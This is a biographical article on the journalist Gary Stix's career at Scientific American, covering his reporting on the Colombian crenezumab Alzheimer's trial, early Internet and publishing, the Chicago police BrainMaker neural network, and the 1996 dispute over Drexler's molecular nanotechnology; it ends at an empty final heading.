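# Gary Stix: his career and writing at Scientific American

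## From technology reporter to brain editor: Stix's career, 1987 to 2025

Gary Stix is an American science journalist who worked at the magazine *Scientific American* from June 1990 until he retired in April 2025. For roughly his first twenty years there he wrote mostly about technology. For the last fifteen his beat, the subject area that a journalist follows, was the brain. Along the way he took positions in several long-running disputes: over molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of objects by placing molecules or atoms one by one under machine control), over drugs meant to sharpen healthy minds, over copying a mind into a computer, and over machine intelligence. He and his wife, Miriam Lacob, also wrote a technology primer, *Who Gives a Gigabyte?*

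Many profiles still list Stix as a senior editor, but the biography on Scientific American's website now has "formerly" before the title. As of May 2026, the list of his articles there ended with *The Past 35 Years of Science and Technology from Our Editor*, Rachel Feltman's farewell interview with him for the magazine's podcast. He seems to have published nothing since.

### From IEEE Spectrum to Scientific American

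Stix has an undergraduate degree in journalism from New York University. Before *Scientific American*, he spent three years at *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, according to the World Science Festival's speaker biography, *Gary Stix*. Counting back from June 1990 suggests he arrived there in 1987. His earliest by-line in Beebe (2020), *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in IEEE Spectrum (1980–1989)*, is from March 1988, on software that helps architects plan for daylight.

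Beebe lists ten articles by Stix for 1988 and 1989, on a mix of engineering subjects. "Working hot: life at 765 kV" (September 1988) takes its title from the line workers' word for a live wire. "1969 Moon Lander" (November 1988) covered engineering history, and "Bhopal: a tragedy in waiting" (June 1989) examined the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in India. Other pieces dealt with flat-panel displays and with what defence firms might do as military spending fell. His survey of data communications appeared in January 1990, five months before he changed magazines. It is the most suggestive of these articles in hindsight, since Beebe's index terms for it include TCP/IP, the set of rules on which the Internet runs, and OSI, the rival standard that lost.

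When Stix joined *Scientific American*, it had been published since 1845. He dated its great period to the launch of Sputnik in 1957, when the United States decided that it had to do better at science and technology, and said he kept meeting readers who had forty years of back issues in the garage. Unlike most newsstand magazines, it has long had working scientists write many of its features. A staff editor finds the scientist, commissions the article and revises the draft until an outsider can follow it. Stix gave Feltman an example from 2017, a feature on organoids (small clumps of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells) by Jürgen Knoblich of the Institute of Molecular Biotechnology in Vienna. Editors also report and write under their own names, as Stix often did. This double role matters for the disputes he entered, because he was judging research programmes as a reporter while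 his colleagues were inviting researchers to make their own case in the same pages.

Editing at Scientific American was slow in 1990. An editor carried an article on a floppy disk to make a printout, and the copy desk edited on paper. When corrections came in, one copy editor read the changes aloud to another. Stix covered technology throughout the 1990s, from magnetically levitated trains to the early commercial Internet, and started a column on intellectual property late in the decade.

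### Special projects

In April 2001 the editor in chief, John Rennie, brought out a redesigned *Scientific American*. According to *Grow young or die* (2001), a report on the National Association of Science Writers website about a panel of science-magazine editors, Rennie apologised for the pain the redesign had caused readers but defended the decision. Science magazines in general were trying to attract a younger audience. Some readers complained about the redesign, but most liked it.

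In the years before he moved to neuroscience, Stix was special projects editor. He was responsible for the annual single-topic issue, and he conceived and produced issues on Albert Einstein, Charles Darwin, climate change and nanotechnology. Unlike a feature editor, the editor of a single-topic issue has to divide the subject into parts, choose a writer for each, and keep a dozen specialists from repeating one another.

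The September 2002 issue on time is the best known of these. Its contents (Scientific American, 2002) included a history of timekeeping by William Andrewes and two articles by the physicist Paul Davies, one arguing that the flow of time is an illusion and the other explaining how one might build a time machine. George Musser wrote about physicists' trouble finding a place for time in their theories, and asked whether philosophers could help. Stix's own essay, "Real Time", was about the quickening pace of life.

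The issue won a National Magazine Award, one of the main prizes in American magazine publishing. Infoplease's *2003 National Magazine Awards* lists the category as Single-Topic Issue and the ceremony date as May 7, 2003. Rennie's *Scientific American*, a page about the magazine on his website, identifies the winner as "A Matter of Time" and mentions an earlier award of the same kind for a September 1996 issue on cancer. The 2003 award went to the magazine rather than to Stix, who oversaw the issue.

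### The brain beat

Stix changed subjects after an editor asked the staff, sometime in the 2000s, to pick beats. He had by then written skeptically about uploading brains and about drugs for cognitive enhancement (raising a healthy person's thinking above its normal level), and around 2010 he took on neuroscience. Scientific American's list of his articles from the period covers a mix of subjects. It includes short histories of the stirrup and the intermittent windshield wiper; "Turbocharging the Brain", on pills to make people smarter; and "Using Light and Genes to Probe the Brain", on optogenetics, a technique in which researchers genetically alter nerve cells so that they can control them with light.

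One of his first large pieces on the new beat was "The Neuroscience of True Grit", in the March 2011 issue. Stix started from the premise that most people recover surprisingly well from tragedy, and explored where that resilience comes from. He also looked at resilience outside the laboratory, with a companion article on Comprehensive Soldier Fitness, a very large US Army programme to teach psychological resilience, and a further post on atheists' objections to it.

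By August 2012 Stix also had a blog, "Talking back". A colleague introduced it in Scientific American's *Welcome Talking back the newest blog at #SciAmBlogs*, explaining that Stix had more to say about science at editorial meetings than there was time for, because the editors had to decide on pitches and manuscripts. They didn't want to cut him short, so they urged him to write it down elsewhere. The colleague called him "a living compendium of knowledge (and opinion)" and admitted having no idea what the blog would cover.

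Scientific American's list of Stix's work from these years ranges from the unexplained kidney disease killing sugar-cane workers in Central America to the Nazi biological warfare programme at Dachau. In his neuroscience coverage, he paid attention to weak evidence. He reported on an analysis of 314 neuroscience articles in leading journals, which found that more than half lacked adequate checks that their statistically significant results were real. An earlier Scientific American list of his work includes a post titled "Best Evidence for Brain Training Falls Short".

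His early years on the beat overlapped with the BRAIN Initiative, the research programme that President Barack Obama announced in 2013. Stix described it to Feltman as a recognition that brain science needed more organisation and, above all, better tools, because some very basic questions were still open. Researchers had neither a full list of the brain's cell types nor a diagram of its wiring. By 2025 they had completed a wiring diagram for an insect, but Stix thought one for the human brain, with its roughly 100 trillion connections, was still far off. "A Look under the Hood", one of his posts from the time of the initiative, also argued that technology to image brain circuits and switch them on and off would move the field forward.

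### Alzheimer's disease and the Colombian trial

Stix followed one Alzheimer's story on and off for fifteen years. In June 2010, his Scientific American article *Alzheimer's: Forestalling the Darkness with New Approaches* described a proposed drug trial in healthy people in Colombia who carried a gene that would give them the disease. The researchers thought they might begin the next year, and were discussing how to get a small particle accelerator to Medellín to make the radioactive tracers needed for brain scans. Dosing began in late 2013, and Stix went to see it. His account, *Latin America Spearheads a Global Effort to Find an Effective Alzheimer's Drug*, ran in the magazine's May 2015 issue as "Lifting the Curse of Alzheimer's".

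The 26 extended families live in the province of Antioquia and have more than 5,000 members. Over 1,000 of them carry a mutation known locally as Paisa, after the regional nickname for the people. The mutation is in the *PSEN1* gene on chromosome 14 and dates back to the time of the conquistadors. Anyone who inherits one copy, from either parent, will most likely have Alzheimer's before the age of 50. The neurologist Francisco Lopera, who grew up partly in a town that many of the families come from, had been tracing their genealogies since the 1980s, at times with a military convoy to get him through the fighting between the army and guerrillas. In 1995 he and American colleagues identified the mutation.

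Inherited Alzheimer's of this kind makes up only about 1 percent of cases, but it interests drug companies because it lets them test treatments before symptoms begin. Of 413 trials of Alzheimer's treatments between 2002 and 2012, more than 99 percent had failed. One explanation was that the drugs came too late, because nerve cells may already be dying by the time a person forgets things. Testing that idea requires treating people who are still well. In the general population this is hugely expensive, because nobody can tell who will fall ill or when, so a trial has to enrol great numbers of people and wait. Researchers know that the Colombian carriers will fall ill and roughly at what age, so they can count back ten or fifteen years to decide when to start treatment.

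The drug was crenezumab, an antibody from Genentech. It binds to amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and its makers hoped it would help remove the fragment. They were relying on the amyloid hypothesis, then about thirty years old, which holds that toxic protein fragments cause the disease. Crenezumab had already failed in 2014 in American patients with mild to moderate symptoms, though further analysis suggested a possible benefit in the earliest stages. Genentech, the Banner Alzheimer's Foundation and the US National Institutes of Health had put more than $100 million into the Colombian effort.

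Stix reported a plan for 300 participants: 100 carriers on the drug, 100 carriers on a placebo and 100 non-carriers on a placebo. The plan included non-carriers because, if the researchers had enrolled only carriers, everyone they accepted would have learned that they were going to get Alzheimer's. Secrecy mattered in Antioquia because even healthy relatives could lose their insurance or a marriage if people associated their surname with the disease. When Lopera heard that visiting journalists meant to print patients' surnames, with the patients' permission, he objected strongly.

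The trial ultimately enrolled 252 people. Slides by one of its leaders list 85 carriers on crenezumab, 84 carriers on placebo and 83 non-carriers (Langbaum, 2022). Participants were between 30 and 60 years old and had no cognitive impairment at the start. Neither they nor the investigators knew who was getting the drug. Treatment lasted five to eight years, depending on when a person joined, because everyone stopped at the same time.

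*Safety and efficacy of crenezumab in cognitively unimpaired carriers*, the main results paper, reports that the dose started at 300 milligrams under the skin every two weeks and later rose to 720 milligrams. Participants then had the option of switching to 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, given into a vein every four weeks. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, the final dose is 4,200 milligrams every four weeks, seven times the amount given over four weeks at the start.

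The researchers took two primary measures every six months and converted them into yearly rates of change. One was a composite score from several cognitive tests. The other was a score from a memory test of how well a person could retrieve learned items when given a hint. Secondary measures included brain scans for amyloid and the time until a participant developed mild impairment or dementia.

On June 16, 2022, Roche (2022), Genentech's parent company, announced that crenezumab had missed both primary measures and had not slowed or prevented decline. The differences mostly favored the drug, and *Advancements in dementia research, diagnostics, and care in Latin America*, a review from a 2023 symposium, reports the same pattern across the primary and secondary outcomes, but none were statistically significant. With about 85 people in each carrier group, the results could reflect either a small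 benefit or none.

Stix had called the trial the best test to date of the amyloid hypothesis, and had said that if it and other prevention trials then starting in the United States failed, researchers would have to look seriously at alternatives. The trial did fail, but that is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than his wording suggested. Alzforum's *API Colombian Trial of Crenezumab Missed Primary Endpoints*, from a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, quotes David Knopman of the Mayo Clinic, who found the outcome disappointing but "not altogether unpredicted", given the drug's earlier failures and its inability to clear amyloid from the brain to any extent. A drug that doesn't clear amyloid cannot show whether clearing it would help. When Stix summed up the trial for Feltman in 2025, he spoke of a drug that removes amyloid, which crenezumab was supposed to do but, by Knopman's account,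 did not.

*Baseline and placebo-related imaging, cerebrospinal fluid, plasma biomarker, and cognitive findings*, a later paper on the same participants, shows a further complication. At the start, 55 percent of the carriers already had substantial amyloid plaques on their scans, although none had symptoms. During the follow-up, 32.9 percent of the carriers with plaques became cognitively impaired, compared with 6.8 percent of the carriers without plaques and none of the non-carriers. So for more than half the carriers, the trial tested treatment before symptoms, as intended, but well after plaques had begun to build up. It could not show whether an effective drug given even earlier would prevent the disease.

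Other parts of Stix's 2015 report have held up better. The project head at Genentech had told him she expected these families to turn up for their injections more reliably than volunteers in the United States or Europe. He had met one of them, a 40-year-old named Hugo who tended horses and travelled 20 miles to Medellín every two weeks without knowing whether he was getting the drug. Ultimately, 94 percent of participants completed the trial. Stix had also suggested that the clinics and expertise built up in Medellín would remain valuable even if crenezumab failed. The 2023 symposium review credits the project with discovering genetic variants that protect some people against the disease, and at the briefing on the failure Eric Reiman of the Banner Alzheimer's Institute said the initiative would keep working with the families.

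## Reporting new technology in the 1990s, and "Who Gives a Gigabyte?"

Much of the technology that Stix covered in the 1990s was unfinished, and it was unclear whether it would work or sell. The subtitles of his shorter pieces were often questions. In November 1993, for example, he asked whether commercial airliners should carry high-tech protection, and whether industrial chemists could replace benzene, a carcinogen made from petroleum, with sugar.

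### Electronic networks

"Domesticating Cyberspace" appeared in August 1993, in an issue that also had features on dismantling nuclear warheads and controlling chaotic systems (Scientific American (1993)). Stix later told Feltman that he was interested in how electronic communications would provide entertainment, news and shopping.

The Internet was new to most readers that summer. Wright (1993), in *Overhearing the Internet*, counted 173 stories mentioning it in major American newspapers between June and mid-August, compared with 22 a year earlier. According to *Two Cultures, the Internet and Interactive TV*, a paper from the period, the number of computers connected to the Internet rose from about 1.3 million in January 1993 to 2.2 million a year later, and perhaps 20 million people used it. Interactive television was the other candidate for bringing such services into the home. Its advantage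 was that nearly every household already owned a television.

Stix read one sentence of the article aloud to Feltman. It said that universities, government agencies, community organisations and some business users of e-mail were moving to the Internet, and described the migration as "stirrings of mass appeal for electronic networking beyond the automated teller machine". The comparison made sense because cash machines were the one computer network that ordinary people used every week. The sentence was also cautious, since Stix reported that others saw signs of mass appeal, and the groups he listed were mostly institutions, not households. Mosaic, the browser that made the web easy for newcomers to use, didn't reach Windows until later that year.

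He told Feltman that AOL, which sold subscribers access to its own network of news, chat and shopping, had looked like perhaps the leading contender to provide these services. He now found that idea "absolutely hilarious". His memory probably fits the mid-1990s better than August 1993, when AOL was still smaller than CompuServe and Prodigy. The forecast went wrong because it assumed one company would assemble the services and sell them to the public. On the Internet any computer can exchange data with any other, and Stix said people only gradually realized this could let everyone in the world communicate.

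Stix wrote repeatedly about how networks would affect publishing. In February 1994 he published a short piece titled "Extra! Extra! Newspaper Publishers Reinvade Cyberspace". The newspaper company Knight-Ridder had already tried an electronic news service for the home, Viewtron, which it closed in 1986. Stix's December 1994 feature, *The Speed of Write*, described scientists who were sending each other research reports over electronic networks, "from first inspiration to final result". Some even let others watch live experiments online.

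The main attraction of posting papers electronically was speed. A scientist who sends a paper to a journal usually waits months while other specialists review it and the journal prepares it for print. The physicist Paul Ginsparg, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran an electronic archive where physicists could post a paper before any of this happened and colleagues could read it almost immediately. The Scientist's *Use Of Electronic Preprints By Scientists Poses Challenges To Publishers*, an article from later in the decade, called him perhaps the most prominent proponent of scientific communication without publishers. By then his archive held more than 40,000 papers. Publishers replied that they would still have an important role.

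The subheading of Stix's article predicted only that publishers and libraries "may never be the same", which was about right. Ginsparg's archive, now called arXiv, has more than two million papers, and in much of physics, researchers read new work there first. But most of them still send their papers to journals, because hiring committees and funders want evidence of peer review.

### Trains, air traffic and concrete

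Stix also wrote longer "trends" articles, each surveying a whole field of engineering. The three he mentioned to Feltman were about magnetically levitated (maglev) trains, the need to upgrade air traffic control, and "designer concrete", which engineers mix to have particular properties, such as unusual strength.

Magnets hold a maglev train just above or around a guideway and push it along, so at speed it has no rolling friction and can go faster than a conventional train. The main difficulty is cost. A maglev train cannot run on existing track, so a railway has to build the whole route before it can carry anyone between cities. A high-speed maglev line opened in Shanghai in the early 2000s, but the United States still has none.

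Everyone agreed that the air traffic control system needed replacing, but it had to keep working while engineers replaced it. In 1994 the US Federal Aviation Administration cancelled much of its main modernisation programme after years of delays and rising costs. More than thirty years later, Stix told Feltman that the system "still needs upgrading".

### The Chicago police and BrainMaker

The December 1994 issue also carried "Bad Apple Picker: Can a Neural Network Help Find Problem Cops?" A neural network is a program of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples. The Chicago Police Department had bought one called BrainMaker that year, and in July its superintendent announced that the program would pick out officers who needed more supervision, training or counselling.

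The idea came from Terry Heckart, a graduate student at Bowling Green State University, according to *Neural Network Red-Flags Police Officers With Potential For Misconduct*, an account by the software's maker, California Scientific. Heckart told the department that neural networks become more reliable as the number of variables grows, and that they can cope with missing data. Raymond Risley, who ran internal affairs, said the ability to cope with missing data was the deciding factor. Police Professional's *Forecasting officer 'aggression' technique can be template for performance and training* reports that the department started the project partly because the police union had complained that human supervisors were arbitrary and subjective.

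The department began with the records of about 200 officers who had been dismissed or had resigned under investigation. The program used facts about each officer, such as age, sex, race, education, marital status, traffic accidents, lost badges or weapons, and how often the officer was off sick. Burke (1995), in *Predicting Police Misconduct With a Neural Network Program*, describes how the program compared these officers with those who had not been discharged and learned the patterns in the first group. In such training, the program calculates a score for each officer by combining the facts, weighting some more than others. It then compares the score with what happened to that officer. When the score is wrong, a formula adjusts the weights slightly, and the program recalculates the score. Once the weights separate the two groups well enough, the department can use them to score officers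 whose future is unknown.

BrainMaker checked the records of 12,500 serving officers and flagged 91, about half of whom were already in a counselling programme. Risley told Helmore (1996), in *Neural nets make Chicago blues see red*, that the department was very pleased and that "the old method just can't compete". But the overlap with the counselling list shows only that the program often picked the same officers as the supervisors. To find out whether the program was better than the supervisors, the department would have had to follow the other half, and a similar group of unflagged officers, and see who later got into trouble. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

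The union, the Fraternal Order of Police, hated the program. Its president, William Nolan, compared it to Big Brother and suggested that if it was so good, detectives should have it to solve all the murders. Helmore found that statisticians and computer experts objected instead that a neural network doesn't show how it reaches a conclusion. An officer on the list couldn't find out which facts had put him there, so he could hardly dispute them. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, called the approach "voodoo".

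The department answered that the program only supplemented the supervisors. Staff checked the list and took off officers who clearly didn't belong on it, and an officer who refused counselling would face no penalty. California Scientific argued that software "can hold no personal grudges", so it could not be biased the way a supervisor can. This argument is weak because the program learned from dismissals, which supervisors and investigators had decided. If they had been quicker to punish some kinds of officer than others, the program would learn the same bias, all the more easily because race and sex were among its inputs.

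It would also tend to miss the kinds of officer the department had failed to catch. In the mid-1990s, prosecutors charged ten officers from two districts in a corruption scandal. Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice*, from June 1998, reports that seven of them had 93 complaints on their records, two of which the department had upheld. The other three had 40 complaints, three of which were upheld. The report also cites an expert's estimate that 200 to 300 officers, about 2 percent of the force, accounted for 20 to 25 percent of brutality complaints. Counting all complaints, whether upheld or not, might have found many of the officers the department was looking for.

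BrainMaker lasted less than two years. The head of internal affairs said in a deposition that it had produced quarterly reports from the start of 1995 until mid-1996. Human Rights Watch could not establish what, if anything, the department had done about the officers named in them, and the reports had gone missing. Lawyers for people alleging police abuse claimed that a sergeant in internal affairs deleted the lists once the lawyers began asking for them. The department's general counsel said only that it had been unable to implement the program and that an alert system from 1983 was still in place. View From The Ground's *Kicking the Pigeon # 13*, part of a series on police abuse in Chicago, says that the department abandoned BrainMaker in 1996 after intense resistance from the union.

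Stix's article came out just before the first of those quarterly reports, so he could not have known how well the program would do. The article's subtitle asked whether a neural network could help. No one learned the answer from the Chicago experiment, because the department dropped the program without testing its predictions and the records disappeared.

The idea returned in September 2020, when Chicago launched the Officer Support System, which also uses machine learning to flag officers at high risk and offer them help. The city developed it with the University of Chicago Crime Lab, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. By then, some of the most likely critics had accepted the principle. In a joint statement in 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union and 16 other organisations pointed out that police could use predictive tools to anticipate misconduct by officers,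 and that most departments had not done so.

### Patents and goats

Stix remembered starting his intellectual property column in the late 1990s, but the patent columns headed "Staking Claims" ran in the early 2000s, so he may have put the date a little early. He told Feltman that some stories dealt with legal puzzles, such as how to patent a gene, and others followed an invention from idea to market, such as a sensor that could detect odours better than a dog.

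Nobody invents a gene, but for years the US patent office treated a stretch of DNA as an invention once somebody had isolated it from the body and shown a use for it. Supporters said that companies would not pay for the research without patents, while opponents said that a patent on a gene could stop other laboratories from testing patients for that gene. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that isolating natural DNA does not make it patentable, but that DNA made in a laboratory can be patented if its form is not found in nature.

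"The Land of Milk and Money", from 2005, was about goats that make a human medicine called antithrombin. This blood protein helps prevent clots, and people who inherit a shortage of it are in particular danger during surgery and childbirth. The usual source is donated human blood. The company that developed the goats instead attached the human antithrombin gene to DNA that switches genes on in the udder, put the combination into goat embryos, and bred from the animals that carried it. The females produce antithrombin in their milk, and the company purifies it.

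This was a good subject for a column on how inventions reach the market, because the company had to work out the biology and also persuade regulators that a drug from a farm animal was as safe and consistent as one from a factory. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2009, its first approval of a medicine from a genetically engineered animal. Stix told Feltman in 2025 that the goats were still in use.

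### Who Gives a Gigabyte?

Stix wrote *Who Gives a Gigabyte?* with Miriam Lacob while he was still on the technology beat. Wiley published it in hardback in 1999 and in paperback in 2000. Its subtitle, *A Survival Guide for the Technologically Perplexed*, shows it was meant for people who used or read about new technology without understanding how it worked. *Booklist* and *Choice*, which librarians read when deciding what to buy, reviewed it. *Scientific American* praised it, but that counts for less because Stix worked there. It appears to be the only book Stix has written.

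## The 1996 dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Stix's "trends" article *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (1996) met a much rougher reception than the ones he wrote on trains and concrete. It ran for six pages in the April issue and covered molecular nanotechnology and its chief advocate, the engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler's supporters posted a rebuttal before April began, and the argument continued until August.

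### Drexler's proposal

Drexler described molecular nanotechnology for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His central idea was the assembler, a hypothetical molecule-sized machine that would build objects by controlling where molecules meet. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random and react wherever they fit. An assembler would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and hold it there until it bonded.

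*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes one of Drexler's designs, a tool for adding carbon to an object. The tool pushes a carbon-tipped molecule into a strained double bond on the object's surface. It then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond holding the carbon to the tool. Finally, it pulls away, which breaks the rest of the bond and leaves the carbon on the object.

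Drexler held that no physical law forbids such a machine, because living cells already contain something similar. The ribosome builds proteins by joining amino acids in an order set by a strand of RNA. *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004), a study of how people write about nanotechnology, quotes Drexler's summary of the argument: "molecular machines in the cell demonstrate that molecular machines work". Drexler also traced the idea to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He proposed starting with designed proteins, which would build machines from tougher materials. Those machines would then build general-purpose assemblers.

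Drexler expected assemblers to lead to factories as clean as forests that could make almost anything from common materials, machines that repair cells and prolong life, and a new space programme. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), he predicted that all this would arrive within a few decades.

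Copying mattered because a single assembler would be too slow to be useful. Even at a generous rate of a billion atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 million years to build one gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A trillion assemblers could do it in less than a minute, and if each one built another, a single machine would become a trillion after about 40 doublings.

### The case Stix made

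Stix reported from the fourth nanotechnology conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded in Palo Alto in 1986. He called the believers "nanoists" and contrasted their prophecy of abundance with the doubts of researchers who already worked at the nanometre scale. Those doubts were his best argument, because few readers can check a simulation of a molecular gear and it makes sense to ask people who work with molecules. He was also right about what they thought. Three years later, MIT Technology Review found that few experimenters in chemistry, physics or materials science accepted the idea of mechanical assemblers. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew.

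Stix named as a critic David Jones, the scientist who wrote a humorous column as "Daedalus". Jones had attacked Drexler's programme in *Nature* on April 27, 1995, in a review of Ed Regis's book *Nano!* Jones and his critics disagreed partly about thermodynamics and information. An assembler needs energy, a way to get rid of heat, and instructions for placing every molecule, so it is reasonable to ask how trillions of them could run at once.

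Stix closed with Feynman's idea of "cargo cult" science. In a 1974 speech, Feynman described Pacific islanders who had seen aircraft bring supplies during the war and built imitation runways to bring the planes back. They copied everything they could see, but no planes landed. Stix suggested that the nanoists had the conferences and computer models of a science without its results. This ending caused him the most trouble, because Feynman was also the nanoists' hero.

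### From March to August

The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* gives the fullest chronology, though it is one side's partisan account. On March 19, Foresight published a complete rebuttal by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Three days later Carl Feynman, a computer scientist and Richard's son, wrote to the magazine. He said he had discussed nanotechnology at length with his father, and that his father would have found this use of the cargo-cult idea "quite unreasonable". *Chemical & Engineering News*, published by the American Chemical Society, covered the quarrel in April.

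On April 5, *Scientific American* demanded that Foresight not publish any quotations from the article on the Web, and said the "proper way" to comment was a letter to the editor. Foresight replied on April 13 that its quotations were fair use, the rule in American copyright law that lets critics quote what they are criticising. Foresight had the stronger argument, because a point-by-point rebuttal is hard to follow without the passages it answers, and the magazine had put only two paragraphs of the article online.

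John Rennie, the editor in chief, defended the article in a letter on May 10. Foresight complained that it still contained no technical case against Drexler, only a claim that Rennie could get one if he tried. Merkle replied on May 14 and remarked on "the curious omission of David Jones", so Rennie seems not to have relied on the one critic who had raised technical objections in print. Drexler answered the same day, and on May 18 Foresight published Rennie's letter with its own rebuttal.

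In late May the magazine posted a new Web article with links to nanotechnology research at places such as Caltech and IBM. Foresight calls this a correction, which overstates the change, since by Foresight's own description the magazine added links and did not withdraw anything.

The August issue carried four letters. James Haw, of Texas A&M University, supported the article. Carl Feynman and Edward Reifman criticized it, and Reifman said Stix had taken his conference remark out of context. Drexler sent a short note pointing readers to the online critique. The editors answered that readers would find "little in the way of specific cited errors" there.

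Many more people had written in. The Foresight Institute has 17 protest letters on its site, including Carl Feynman's. Their unanimity is less impressive than it looks. Nine have the address of Foresight's rebuttal page in their e-mail headers, so their writers probably sent them from that page. Two of the other writers had helped pay for Foresight's prize. Still, the letters raised objections that Stix's side needed to answer.

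### Can a design for an unbuilt machine be science?

According to an analysis López cites, one of the key issues in the dispute was what counts as scientific practice. Drexler relied on theory and computer models, while most of his critics considered experiment the mark of good science. Their best argument is that experiments reveal problems nobody thought to include in the model, such as dirt that keeps a gear from turning smoothly.

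Drexler compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. Carl Feynman made the same comparison and added that his father had offered cash prizes in his 1959 talk for feats of miniaturisation that nobody had yet managed. An engineer can calculate whether a structure will be strong enough or will overheat before anyone builds it, and others can check the calculation.

On this question Drexler's side was right. Richard Feynman's complaint was about researchers who don't report what might make their results wrong, which has little to do with whether the machine exists yet. *Nanosystems* deals with heat, vibration and error rates at length. Merkle also answered Jones in detail. In *Daedalus*, a mailing-list post, Sullivan (1997) reported that Merkle said in November 1997 that Jones had never replied. But the comparison with spaceflight is slightly too favorable to Drexler, because the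 engineers who planned satellites already had rockets that flew.

### Were the portraits fair?

Several correspondents objected more to Stix's descriptions of people than to his doubts. They said he had likened the conference-goers to acolytes and Drexler to Mr. Peabody, the cartoon dog who wears glasses and travels through time. J. Storrs Hall of Rutgers University thanked Stix for leaving out "the devastating technical critique that I look like Yosemite Sam".

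Stix could reasonably have replied that he was covering a movement as well as a theory. When people predict abundance and very long lives, a reporter should tell readers who they are and what they hope for. The independent reporter for MIT Technology Review later saw much the same scene. Merkle was a director of a cryonics organisation, which freezes the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. Drexler told the 1998 conference that there was "no controversy" over who was right.

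Those facts belonged in the story, but the comparison of Drexler to Mr. Peabody did not, because Drexler's appearance has no bearing on whether a carbon atom will stick. David Naegle, an engineer at Silicon Graphics who had been at the conference, pointed out that spaceflight and nuclear power had attracted eccentrics too. He wanted to know whether the central idea was valid, and he had a right to expect more on that from a six-page story.

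### From "not forbidden" to buildable

The technical question outlasted the others. Michael Norton, a chemist at Marshall University, gave the optimists' view in a letter to the magazine in June 1996. He argued that if the laws of physics are the only obstacle and they allow assemblers, then assemblers are inevitable, even if they take a thousand years. This doesn't follow, because the laws of physics permit many arrangements of atoms that nobody can reach. Every intermediate stage also has to hold together, and something has to build the first machine. Drexler's argument was better, since he had a route in mind and the ribosome as an example, but a ribosome makes soft, folded proteins in water, whereas Drexler wanted stiff, diamond-like machinery.

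In April 1997 *Scientific American* published a more hopeful article on its website. It described simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center of gears made from carbon nanotubes, and called such parts "certainly plausible". Foresight Institute staff took this as vindication. The simulations were evidence that a finished gear could turn, but not that anyone could make one.

The magazine returned to the subject in September 2001, in the single-topic issue that Stix oversaw. This time Drexler had his own article, "Machine-Phase Nanotechnology", but most of the other contributors who discussed his ideas opposed them. Whitesides wrote that the assembler was "more appealing as metaphor than as reality". The issue also covered working research, such as nanowires and medical diagnosis. In *Little Big Science*, Stix (2001) asked what nanotechnology was and whether it would meet its goals. He was still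 dismissive of Drexler, but kinder than in the cargo cult comparison. According to the Foresight Institute's *Special issue of Scientific American devoted to nanotech* (2001), he compared Drexler's contribution to that of *Star Trek*, a fantasy that might nonetheless draw people into the field.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, supplied the technical argument that had been missing in 1996. His answer to when Drexler's robots would arrive was "never", according to the subtitle of Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). Finney (2001) posted excerpts to a mailing list and remarked that people who knew Smalley's criticisms would find nothing new. Smalley had already made both of his main points in a 1997 newspaper interview, Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an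 Atomic Bricklayer*.

Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, not only on the two that join. Ten or 20 atoms may be involved, and each can move in three directions, so controlling 20 atoms means controlling 60 separate motions. He imagined an assembler with a manipulator for each atom. But the reaction happens in a space about one nanometre across, and the manipulators are also made of atoms, so they would not all fit. This is the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the manipulator and not come off in the right place.

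Drexler and seven colleagues wrote replies, which the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a sister organisation of Foresight, posted online. In a 2003 open letter to Smalley, Drexler called Smalley's fingers argument a straw man. He said he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, never gripping individual atoms. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so an enzyme can guide a reaction without holding each atom separately. This answers the 2001 article well, and Smalley more or less accepted it.

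Smalley then said that an assembler that works like an enzyme presumably needs water, and that enzymes in water cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked what would replace the water if the assembler worked dry. Drexler answered that the machinery would. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together at the right angle and keep unwanted ones apart, so that each tool could carry out about a million reliable reactions a second. Smalley replied that when an arm pushes two molecules together, they usually won't react in the way one wants. In the letters that Baum presents, Smalley says he has never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably is anything but "a very, very short list".

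Smalley and Drexler disagreed over how many reactions a tool can carry out without a liquid around it, a much narrower dispute than "never" suggests. In 1997 Smalley had told Pescovitz that the robot's finger would need a catalyst or enzyme at its end, "and then I think you can do it". Drexler said that groups of atoms beside the reactive one could do a catalyst's work. Neither had the experiments to settle the question.

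Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the debate as part of a struggle over whose research counts as nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation. Smalley was a leading advocate of a national research programme and worried that talk of dangerous nanorobots would turn the public against it. This gave him a motive to dismiss assemblers, but it doesn't show that his chemical objections were wrong.

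### What has happened since

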